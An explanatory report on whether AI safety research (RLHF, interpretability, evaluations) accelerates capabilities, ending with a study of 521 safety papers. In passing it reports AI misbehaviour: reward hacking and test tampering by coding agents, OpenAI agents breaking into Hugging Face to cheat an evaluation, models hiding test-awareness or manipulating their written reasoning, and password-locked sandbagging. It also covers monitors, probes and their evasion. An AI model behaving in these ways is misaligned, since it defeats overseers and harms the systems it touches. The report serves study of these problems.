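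Another commenter objected that if others would soon have developed RLHF, then Christiano's work did little for safety either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters in most of science. That is a fair reply, but it applies to capabilities as well as safety. If RLHF arrived a year early, safety researchers gained a year's use of it, and so did everyone trying to build better products. If others would soon have developed it anyway, both effects are smaller, but that doesn't show which is larger.

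### How much can a small field contribute?

Christiano also argued that safety researchers probably contribute little to overall progress, because they are few and aren't trying to speed up capabilities. In a comment on the Altman transcript, he estimated that if a tenth of researchers worked on safety and paid no attention to leakage, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. Judging by Silva's count of conference papers, a tenth is a realistic share.

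He compared this with the effect of adding 10% more capabilities researchers, which he put at about 3%. The effect is less than 10% because researchers duplicate one another's work and progress also depends on computing power. The estimate for safety researchers then follows if each contributes less than a third as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does. He acknowledged that both numbers are rough guesses.

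The calculation treats researchers as interchangeable, which is doubtful if a few ideas produce most of the progress. Suppose ten ideas each account for 5% of a year's progress and thousands of small improvements account for the rest. Safety researchers who come up with one of the ten contribute at least 5% of that year's progress. If they do so once every five years, their big ideas contribute an average of 1% a year. Christiano's estimate could be about right for the field as a whole and still be far too low for RLHF.

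One commenter thought safety researchers were unusually likely to have such ideas and gave Christiano's own work on human feedback as the best example. Christiano disagreed. He thought the AI field consistently overrated clever ideas and underrated spending on larger models, and he described RLHF as a straightforward case of training a large model on what one cares about. In his view, people worried about safety had accelerated AI mainly by helping OpenAI build GPT-3, which they did deliberately because they expected a large capability advance.

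GPT-3 was not safety research, so by the definition used here it isn't leakage from a safety method. It might still count as leakage through people, if concern about safety or money for safety work brought the people who built it into the field. If Christiano's account is right, the jobs safety researchers take next are a bigger concern than the papers they publish.

Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He placed himself among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most, but outside the top ten. He has an obvious interest in a low estimate, though he knew better than his critics what the work had involved.

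### Did later alignment methods need it?

RLHF handles problems that people can see, such as rude or unhelpful answers. Christiano expected it to fail when models do work that people can't evaluate, or when a model behaves well in training and badly afterwards. Several proposed solutions also train models on human judgements. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges which argued better. Christiano thought researchers could hardly make progress on such methods before basic RLHF worked. He also thought that systems trained with RLHF would give researchers realistic examples of failure to study.

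He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results on fairly small language models, but later said he had been wrong about the size by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work didn't do well even on GPT-3. He considered this the strongest argument that his work had made little difference, because safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent those years on something that worked with smaller models.

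Some critics thought RLHF harmed safety because it can hide bad behaviour without removing its cause, which may give developers a false sense of security. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to study the underlying problems, and that developers who lacked it would have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes.

He also argued that holding RLHF back would have created an "overhang", in which models could do more than people realised until the public found out all at once. Conjecture replied that nobody can clearly separate revealing a hidden ability from discovering a new one, so closing an overhang early also speeds up capabilities, and later models can build on the ability from the start.

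Later in 2023, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano gave a less favourable account of the trade-off. He said that some alignment makes AI "much more usable" and so contributes to all of AI's other harms. He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had been harmful overall, but much less harmful than a general speed-up, because it also got governments to prepare. He thought that if AI development slowed by a year, the field would later make up half to two thirds of the delay. If the same holds in reverse, a 12-week speed-up in 2022 would have shrunk to between four and six weeks by the time it mattered.

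In the same interview, he argued that if the only harm from faster AI were less time for alignment research, giving up alignment research to gain time would make no sense. That is right for the field as a whole, but a single project can, by speeding up AI, take more time from other researchers than its results make up for.

### AI feedback and step-by-step supervision

Human ratings are slow and expensive, and unreliable on difficult work. Research on scalable oversight is meant to overcome these limits, and some of its results have been useful well beyond safety.

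In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that replaces many human ratings with a model's own. The model criticises and rewrites its answers according to a list of written principles, then compares pairs of answers by the same principles. Those comparisons train a reward model. The aim was to make an assistant harmless without people labelling harmful answers, but a cheap source of ratings is useful for almost any task. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google found that people liked summaries from a model trained on AI feedback about as much as those from one trained on human feedback.

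Other researchers made preference training simpler. *InstructionCP* describes Direct Preference Optimization, a method Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. A later method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable. These improvements made alignment training cheaper for everybody, including developers with no particular interest in safety. They are indirect spillovers from RLHF, and much of the credit belongs to academics who were working on a popular technique.

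Step-by-step supervision, also called process supervision, rewards each step of a model's reasoning as well as or instead of the final answer. Researchers had both safety and capabilities motives for it from the start. The safety argument is that a model rewarded only for results may learn methods people wouldn't approve of, whereas one rewarded for each step has to reason in a way people can follow. The capabilities argument is that models often get maths problems wrong because of a single bad step.

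In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in maths solutions. They used the labels to train a reward model, which picked the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem. It chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers. Lightman and colleagues described this as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. Someone worried that safety research speeds up capabilities could count the same 5.8-point gain as an example, since the work was partly motivated by safety.

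The gain may not have lasted. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it listed reward models that score each reasoning step among its unsuccessful attempts. It found that steps were hard to define and label, and that the model learned to exploit the reward. A safety method can therefore speed up capabilities one year and contribute little to the leading approach two years later.

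### Training on checkable rewards

DeepSeek instead used a program to set the rewards. It compared the model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. In R1-Zero, an experimental version trained without human demonstrations or preferences, this raised accuracy on a maths competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. OpenAI had shown a similar pattern in 2024 with its reasoning model o1, where a hundredfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning raised the score on a similar test from about 33% to 66%.

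Training on checkable rewards did not begin as safety research. Programs had learned board games from wins and losses for decades, and the companies that applied the idea to language models wanted better maths and coding. RLHF may still have helped, since it gave laboratories software and staff for doing reinforcement learning on large language models. DeepSeek's training algorithm is a simplified variant of PPO, which was used to train InstructGPT. But PPO was a general-purpose algorithm from 2017, and laboratories had such strong incentives to improve reasoning that they would probably have built the software and hired the staff fairly soon even without RLHF.

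It is also unclear how much of this progress is new ability. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared reasoning models with the base models they were built on. The reasoning models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when given enough attempts. At least in the models they tested, reinforcement learning mostly increased how often a model gave good answers that the base model could already produce. Preference training probably works similarly, which would explain why it changed people's opinion of GPT-3 so much and GPT-4's exam scores so little.

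### When alignment training makes models worse

Some alignment training lowers capabilities. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 63.7% on a test of factual questions in Chinese, below its predecessor, because safety training had made it refuse some of them. Without that training it would have scored above 70%. R1 probably still had the knowledge to answer the questions it refused.

In 2025, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found that training reasoning models on examples of safe behaviour made them safer but worse at reasoning. Their reasoning declined much less when the examples explained why a request was harmful than when they were short, blunt refusals. A laboratory that wants to preserve its model's reasoning therefore has a commercial motive to use examples with explanations.

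Still, Wang and colleagues' comparison of o3-mini with DeepSeek-V3 shows that a developer can build a much better-behaved model without falling behind on general knowledge. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the safety training itself reduced capabilities, if at all.

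## Do interpretability and evaluation research make models more capable?

Alignment training changes how a model behaves, so it could improve a product. Interpretability and evaluation researchers mostly study models without changing them. Their work adds to capabilities only if someone uses the findings to build or train a better model. This has happened in both fields, but most of the gains measured so far are small or would probably have come soon anyway.

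### Induction heads

The best-known case began with a finding about how language models repeat patterns. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most are Transformers, which use components called attention heads to bring in information from earlier tokens as they process each new one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that complete repeated sequences. When a token from earlier in the text appears again, an induction head makes the token that followed it last time more likely to come next. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

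The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. One head adds information to each token about the token before it, so "sat" now carries the information that it followed "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the other head, the induction head, finds the token that followed the first "cat" and raises the probability of predicting it next. This works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences, so the model isn't just recalling common phrases.

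Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They measured it as the average prediction error on the 500th token minus the average error on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Switching off the heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational.

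Their motive was safety. They hoped that reverse-engineering models would help researchers deal with safety problems more systematically. They also wanted to understand sudden jumps in ability, because dangerous behaviour might appear suddenly too.

### From induction heads to H3

Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the finding to improve a rival to the Transformer. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model keeps a running summary of the text instead:

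xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

Here u is the current input, x is the summary, y is the output, and the model learns A, B, C and D in training. The amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. But state space models were worse than Transformers at predicting language, and it wasn't clear why.

Fu and colleagues looked for the reason with two small tests based on the work on induction heads. In one, a model reads random tokens and has to repeat the token that followed a special marker. In the other, called associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and has to answer "2" when "a" appears again. Small Transformers got everything right on both tests. Two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), did badly on the first test, where guessing would score 5%.

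The researchers concluded that state space models could not recall what came after a particular token or compare tokens with one another. Their design, H3, has a component for each task. One shifts its stored tokens by one position at every step, so the previous token is still available. The other multiplies signals from different positions, which lets the model check for a match. Given the pair "a 3", an H3 layer can store the 3 because "a" came just before it, then output the 3 when "a" appears again.

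The table compares the designs on the marker test and on real web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | Marker test | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 24.9 | not reported |
| GSS | 6.8% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 20.6 | not applicable |

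Used alone, H3 closed most of the gap between state space models and Transformers. The H3 hybrid, which kept two attention layers, beat the Transformer by 1.0 point. The GSS hybrid beat it by 0.8, even though GSS had almost completely failed the marker test, so about four fifths of the advantage was available without the new design. The two attention layers could presumably do the copying that GSS couldn't. These were small models of about 125 million parameters, and the 0.2-point difference between the hybrids may not mean much.

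Some of the paper's other gains were unrelated to interpretability. Fu and colleagues also wrote a faster algorithm for running state space models on graphics chips, which helped them train hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as Transformers.

### Did H3 change frontier models?

When alignment researchers discussed H3 in 2023, some expected it to make little difference. Other capabilities researchers had credited interpretability for their ideas, but none of those ideas had improved the best models. This fits the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods with more human knowledge built in. Few structural changes to neural networks remain useful as models grow. Attention is an exception, as are some lesser-known changes that make deep networks easier to train.

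State space models have lasted better than these researchers expected. In December 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, one of H3's lead authors, introduced a successor called Mamba. It again passed an induction-head test, this time on sequences 4,000 times longer than any in its training. Nvidia has since used Mamba layers in its Nemotron models. A related design, Gated DeltaNet, started as an improvement on Mamba's second version. Since 2025, Alibaba has used it for three out of four layers in some Qwen models. Leading American companies don't publish their models' designs, so outsiders can't tell whether they use anything similar.

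Some large commercial models can therefore be traced partly to safety-motivated interpretability research, but it is unclear how much that research contributed. Researchers were already working on state space models because attention requires a lot of computation for long texts. Someone would probably have noticed these models' poor recall without the research on induction heads, because associative recall was an established test before Transformers existed and the weakness was large. In 2023, Simran Arora and colleagues compared 17 language models and found that poor recall of earlier text explained 82% of the gap between attention and a group of designs that need less computation.

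The gross leakage is real, but the net leakage could be only a few months' head start on one part of an architecture. There are no good data on how long the head start was. Most borrowed ideas have had limited success, but someone who fears leakage still can't conclude that interpretability is safe to fund, since one rare exception could outweigh the rest.

Some critics expect general interpretability findings to help capabilities more than alignment, because capabilities problems are easier and more people work on them. But if developers already have many ways to improve a model, one more may add very little, whereas a single workable method for a hard alignment problem could add a lot. The critics have a better case when they recommend studying how models represent values or deception. An explanation of one of those is less likely than an explanation of memory to suggest a faster architecture.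 (Whether researchers should publish such findings at all is a question for funders' policies.)

### Using interpretability to train models

Since 2025, companies have begun using interpretability more directly, to control what a model learns. The best-known of these companies is Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes training as guesswork, in which developers choose the data, train a model, test it, and try again if they dislike the result. The company wants to see what the model learns from each training example and keep only the useful part.

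For each training example, a computer calculates a gradient, the set of adjustments to all the model's weights that would improve its predictions. Goodfire's researchers break the gradient into components that they can label in ordinary language. In their example, a model trained on maths written in the style of a pirate gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate. A developer could write "stop talking like a pirate", and the software would leave the matching components out of the update.

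If methods for controlling what a model learns work well, they could also improve capabilities a lot. A method that lets a model learn maths from examples written in pirate talk, without picking up the pirate talk, could also help it learn programming without copying irrelevant details. Developers would then need fewer examples to teach any skill. Goodfire promises such efficiency gains and expects much better results from the same computing power. These are still ambitions, and so far its techniques mostly shape fairly simple behaviour.

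The clearest results so far concern hallucinations, in which a model states something false as though it were fact. Goodfire used probes to detect likely false claims and rewarded a model for correcting them. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (2026) reported that Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, became 58% less likely to hallucinate. Its scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so they measured no general gain in capabilities. However, a model that makes up fewer facts is more useful, which could bring in customers.

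Training with a probe might also make the probe less reliable, because the model could learn to make false claims that the probe misses. To reduce that risk, Goodfire's researchers ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, and they found that it could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. They also suggest using one set of interpretability methods for training and another for testing. If these precautions fail on larger models, the method could produce a better product while making the model harder to check, which would be worse for safety than leakage alone.

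Interpretability can also help developers choose training data. In September 2026, Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its models and training data, described one case. Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in an Ai2 model to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the broader capability gains from that stage of training. Preserving those gains doesn't itself make a model more capable, but a developer who can easily fix a side effect may be more willing to use training data that would otherwise cause trouble.

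Related work by academics provides stronger evidence of a capability gain. In 2024, Mengzhou Xia and colleagues used gradients to estimate which training examples would be most useful for a particular task. Training on the best 5% of the data often worked better than training on all of it. Their method builds on influence functions, which interpretability researchers use to trace a model's predictions back to its training data. But influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and Xia's team was trying to improve performance, so safety research deserves little credit for the result.

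Anthropic tested a related idea in 2025. Runjin Chen and colleagues identified patterns of activation linked to traits such as flattery and malice, and adjusted them during training to make the model less likely to pick up those traits. General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, fell little or not at all. Like Goodfire's hallucination work, the method improved behaviour without making the model noticeably more capable.

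### A sixfold gain in maths

*'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in November 2026, researchers at MIT asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights directly. Astra changed about 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Astra was using a method familiar from interpretability, as ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed with three colleagues at UC San Diego. In activation steering, a researcher finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to some behaviour, then pushes the activations along it. An edit to the weights can do the same thing. If W is a matrix of weights and x holds the activations going into it, the output is Wx. Adding the matrix dsᵀ to W changes the output to:

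Wx + (s·x)d

The vector d is the direction of the push, and s·x sets its strength for each input. The San Diego researchers improved the edit further by training s. They also found that Astra had chosen good examples when it built the direction from short invented texts with and without repetition.

The edit fixed one fault. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the original model repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems, and the edit cut this to about 33%. Qwen's makers ship the model with its long "thinking" mode off. With that mode on, the unedited model scores between 44% and 52%, so a user could get the same improvement by changing a setting. When Astra edited a small Gemma model that rarely repeats itself, the maths score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

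The capability gain was therefore close to zero compared with the best way of using the same model. But the experiment shows how easily interpretability methods now spread. Astra looked at the model's failures and chose steering without being told how to fix them. If AI systems can do this for one fault in a small model, developers will probably try it on others, and the people who developed steering to study or control models will have little say in how it is used.

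### A turn towards monitoring

While Goodfire is applying interpretability to training, other teams are moving away from the kind of basic research that produced induction heads. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was shifting towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, and on finding its cause.

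One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and computer systems. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind in December 2025.

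One of the new tools turns activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how two copies of a language model are trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must have carried. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so.

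Anthropic has not published a measured effect of this work on Claude's capabilities. The change of priorities should reduce one kind of leakage into capabilities, because a monitor for deception is less likely to inspire a new architecture than a theory of in-context learning is. It may increase another kind, because when the company traces unwanted behaviour to its cause, it learns what went wrong in training, and some of those lessons will also apply to ordinary mistakes. The findings are also more likely to stay inside one company.

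Interpretability has become valuable to businesses. Goodfire's *Customer Stories* lists scientific discovery and model design, which includes monitoring, as the two main uses of its platform. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over twice what the funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give to AI safety in all of 2026. But OpenAI held the talks while its staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, so the price isn't good evidence that interpretability makes models more capable. In November, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four outside assessors of its safety work, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

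### When a safety test becomes a target

Evaluation research can make models more capable in three ways. Developers may train models to do better on a published test, evaluators may discover how to get better performance from an existing model, and training teams may reuse the evaluators' tasks. The evidence is strongest where a test of a dangerous ability also measures an ability customers want.

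Software engineering is the best example. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere created SWE-bench from real faults in public software projects, but many of the problems were unclear or had unfair tests. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which measures dangerous capabilities, wanted a reliable way to track whether models could act autonomously. It paid 93 software developers to check a sample of 1,699 problems and rejected 68% of the problems. In August 2024, OpenAI published 500 of the remaining problems as SWE-bench Verified.

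Other developers soon adopted the test as a standard measure of coding ability and reported their scores when they released new models. GPT-4o could solve 33% of the problems when the test came out. By November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could solve 81%. Some of the increase may come from models having seen the problems in training, since the software projects are public. But coding assistants did become much better over the same period.

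A cleaner test lets developers see more quickly which training methods work, because a real improvement may barely show up in the score if two-thirds of the problems are faulty. The test also gives companies a public score to compete on. But coding was already one of the most profitable uses of AI, and any large developer could have paid for a similar set of checked problems. OpenAI's work may have saved its competitors some weeks of effort, though nobody has measured this.

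Competition over a score can also produce models that are good at the test and nothing else. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an extreme case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Finding ways around a test takes skill, but the resulting score is weak evidence of the skill the test was supposed to measure.

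### Finding out what a model can already do

A model often has abilities that simple questions don't reveal. Elicitation means getting the model to perform as well as it can, for example with better prompts, more tools or a little extra training. Evaluators need elicitation because a test that misses a dangerous ability gives false reassurance. Developers could also use evaluators' methods to make their products work better.

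Elicitation can have large effects. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques for improving models after their main training. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores as much as using five times the training computation would have, and some as much as using twenty times would have. They wrote the survey to inform AI policy, but most of the techniques came from people who were simply trying to improve performance.

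A 2024 comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomy, suggests that outside evaluators improve a model's capabilities much less than its developer does. METR found that OpenAI's further training had raised GPT-4's score on METR's tasks by 26 percentage points. METR's improvements to the tools and prompts raised it by 8 points, a difference too small to rule out chance. A developer has the model's weights, far more computing power, and a strong reason to find any ability it can sell.

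Safety researchers have also studied how to elicit abilities that a model hides. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the full ability without the password. Interpretability can sometimes also help. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers used it to recover correct answers that a model had been withholding.

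These experiments used abilities the researchers already knew about. There is no well-documented case of a developer building a product around an ability it learned about from a safety evaluator. The lack of known cases is weak evidence, because developers rarely explain where a product idea came from, and much pre-release testing is confidential. If there are any, they are most likely in areas where companies don't look very hard, such as dangerous biological knowledge.

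### Reusing test environments for training

In many recent evaluations, a model attempts a task on a computer and a program scores the result. Reinforcement learning also needs a task, a place to attempt it and an automatic score, so a test environment can become a training environment with little extra work.

A mathematics benchmark shows how easily this happens. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks, co-author of *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, and colleagues published MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, with 7,500 intended for training and 5,000 for testing. For the study of step-by-step supervision described earlier, Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training data. The remaining 500 became MATH-500, the test used in the experiment with Qwen. Hendrycks works on AI safety, but MATH measured ordinary mathematical ability and he didn't present it as safety research,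 so this example isn't leakage as defined here.

OpenAI's MLE-bench is closer to the definition. OpenAI published this set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle in 2024, partly to track the risk that AI systems could speed up AI research without human control. In 2025, Sherry Yang, Joy He-Yueya and Percy Liang used 12 of the competitions to train a model with reinforcement learning. The model had 3 billion parameters, very small by current standards, but after training it beat the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22%.

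The small model improved on the tasks it practised, but the researchers tested it on those same tasks, and it may not have become better at machine learning in general. The competitions were also public before OpenAI collected them. OpenAI prepared the data and the automatic marking, which would have taken another team some time but required no new discovery.

Frontier developers probably reuse tests in this way more than their publications show. They now need huge numbers of tasks for reinforcement learning, and a well-designed safety evaluation may come with working software and scores that are hard to fake. But a few dozen tasks add little for a company that can build or buy thousands. An evaluation would add more if it included a new method for producing tasks automatically.

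### Dangerous abilities and harmful tendencies

Some tests measure a model's dangerous abilities, such as acting autonomously, and others measure its harmful tendencies, such as deceiving people. The difference affects leakage when developers train on the tests. Training a model to score high on an autonomy test makes it able to carry out longer tasks, while training it to score well on a deception test should make it more honest without changing its abilities much.

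How much a test of a dangerous ability speeds up general capabilities depends partly on the demand for that ability. Coding and AI research skills are so valuable to developers that they would use almost any good test of them to improve their models. There is also legitimate demand for skill at finding security flaws, since defenders need it as well as attackers. Detailed knowledge of biological weapons has almost no legitimate customers, and a responsible developer would try to lower its model's score on tests of it. Those tests should therefore contribute very little to general capabilities, though publishing the questions might still help people who want to build such weapons.

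Tests of harmful tendencies can also fail because a model may learn to recognise the test and behave well only there, as Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests is possible. Partly for this reason, outsiders have started checking the tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which the non-profit's staff will work at OpenAI and review how well the company's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Such a review could improve OpenAI's alignment training, but there is no obvious way it would make the models better at maths.

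Reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task, is an exception. Suppose a coding agent passes 40 out of 100 training tasks, 10 of them by tampering with the tests. A quarter of its rewards reinforce cheating. Goodfire has built probes that detect reward hacking as it happens. If a developer used them to withhold those 10 rewards, the agent would become more honest and would probably also learn more programming from the same amount of training. The effect could be large for agents that cheat often, but no one has published a measurement of it.

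### Comparing the fields

Some safety research is pure mathematical theory about how any intelligent agent would reason or make decisions. In 2016, for instance, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, and no leading model is known to rely on it. Such theory can still contribute to capabilities if the researchers who developed it take jobs at AI companies. Theories of how neural networks learn are more likely to advance capabilities, because they apply to the models that companies train.

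The table compares the fields. The last column is a judgement about each field's net effect on general capabilities, since nobody has tested any of these effects in a controlled experiment.

| Research | Main route to capabilities | Evidence | Likely net effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability that explains how models work | Ideas for new architectures | Good evidence that developers used the ideas, little on time saved | Small |
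| Interpretability used in training | Better rewards and choice of data | A few measured results, mostly better behaviour at similar capability | Close to zero, but could grow |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Targets and training tasks | Clear cases of reuse, no estimate of time saved | Small, and largest for coding and AI research |
| Tests of harmful tendencies | Fewer rewards for cheating | Plausible, but no measured case | Close to zero |
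| Pure theory | Researchers who change jobs | No known use in leading models | Close to zero |

The estimate for interpretability in training is the most likely to change. Induction heads gave researchers an idea for improving one part of a model, but a reliable way of choosing what a model learns from each example would help any developer train any skill. It would also be one of interpretability's most useful contributions to safety, because it could keep a model from learning to deceive. A funder can't separate the safety benefit from the capability gain by picking a different topic. They would have to use a project's measurements to see whether its method only removes unwanted behaviour or also lets a model learn ordinary skills from less data.

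## Does safety research depend on more capable models?

Even safety research that adds nothing to capabilities may have to wait for better models. If most of it has to wait, slowing capabilities would slow safety too, and funders could do little to advance safety on its own. AI companies have used this argument to justify building frontier models. The most detailed test of it found that very few published safety results needed a frontier model, though a third benefited from stronger models.

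### The case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the need for safety research on frontier models as a major reason the company exists. It argues that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that methods such as Constitutional AI and debate work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from experiments on them. In Christiano's experience, most work on debate and related ideas did poorly even on GPT-3, which supports the point about methods.

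Anthropic admitted that this creates a difficult trade-off. Research meant to improve safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying models far behind the frontier. The company said it generally didn't publish its capabilities research. It also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

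Sam Altman made a similar argument the same year in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He called discussing safety and capabilities separately a "false dichotomy" and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But he also wanted safety progress to increase relative to capability progress, and thought a slower approach to very powerful AI would be easier to make safe.

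Safety research requires advances in capabilities only if it needs better models than anybody has built. A developer can give outside researchers access to an existing model without making any model more capable. Of Anthropic's reasons, only the worry about near-human-level systems clearly required models that did not exist in 2023.

Some people at Anthropic also think the company has to stay at the frontier. *The Checklist*, by one of its safety researchers, warns that the company's safety work would suffer if it ran short of computing power or missed an important technical shift. This is a reason for one company to keep up with the others rather than a reason to advance the frontier, although the frontier will advance if several companies all try to stay at it.

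Hendrycks and Mazeika had rejected the argument a year earlier. They thought many important safety problems were neglected and could be studied without advancing capabilities, while capabilities research was obviously not neglected. If a safety problem did require a stronger model, they thought safety researchers could wait for others to build one. They also doubted that a well-meaning team could keep a large lead, and thought that even if it could, the money needed to do so might do more good in safety research.

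Their reply works well for a single funder, whose decisions barely affect when better models arrive. It works less well as advice for the whole world, because if everyone slowed down, those models would arrive later.

### What the companies say now

Both companies now support slowing down, for somewhat different reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

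On this view, safety research depended on capability gains in 2023, but now it mostly needs time. Amodei still opposes a complete stop to AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also acknowledges that leading gives a safety-minded company more influence but "also accelerates the field".

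OpenAI's leaders still see safety and capabilities as closely connected. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that concrete progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". He thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a good theory of how models generalise any time soon without help from more powerful AI. But he also believes that no laboratory can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reposted the essay and called it important. A week later, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he said shifting focus towards safety would have drawbacks but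 be worth it.

Pachocki gives two examples of safety and capabilities advancing together. One is RLHF, but researchers first showed that it worked on simulated robots and Atari games, so it is better evidence of leakage than of safety research having to wait for more capable models. The other is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This did have to wait, because it became useful only once laboratories had trained models to reason this way.

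Capability gains are now making this monitoring less reliable, partly because models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki reports that newer models are also better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. They also mix this reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise those messages, and doing so could teach a model to hide its intentions. So a safety method that depends on one advance in capabilities can become less reliable after a later one. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it looks for methods that become more effective as models improve, but acknowledges that nobody has yet proved that greater intelligence can be used to align systems far smarter than people.

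### A study of 521 safety contributions

In 2026, a researcher tested the companies' 2023 claims on 521 safety papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025, taken from three annual reviews of technical AI safety. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read each one, along with information about the most capable model available at the time, and judged how much its central result depended on frontier capabilities. It scored 477 from 1 to 4 and found too little evidence to score the other 44.

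| Score | Meaning | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result needs no experiments on AI models | 12.4% | Mathematical definitions of reward hacking |
| 2 | Models behind the frontier are enough | 52.0% | A defence against unforeseen failures, tested on Llama 2 and smaller models |
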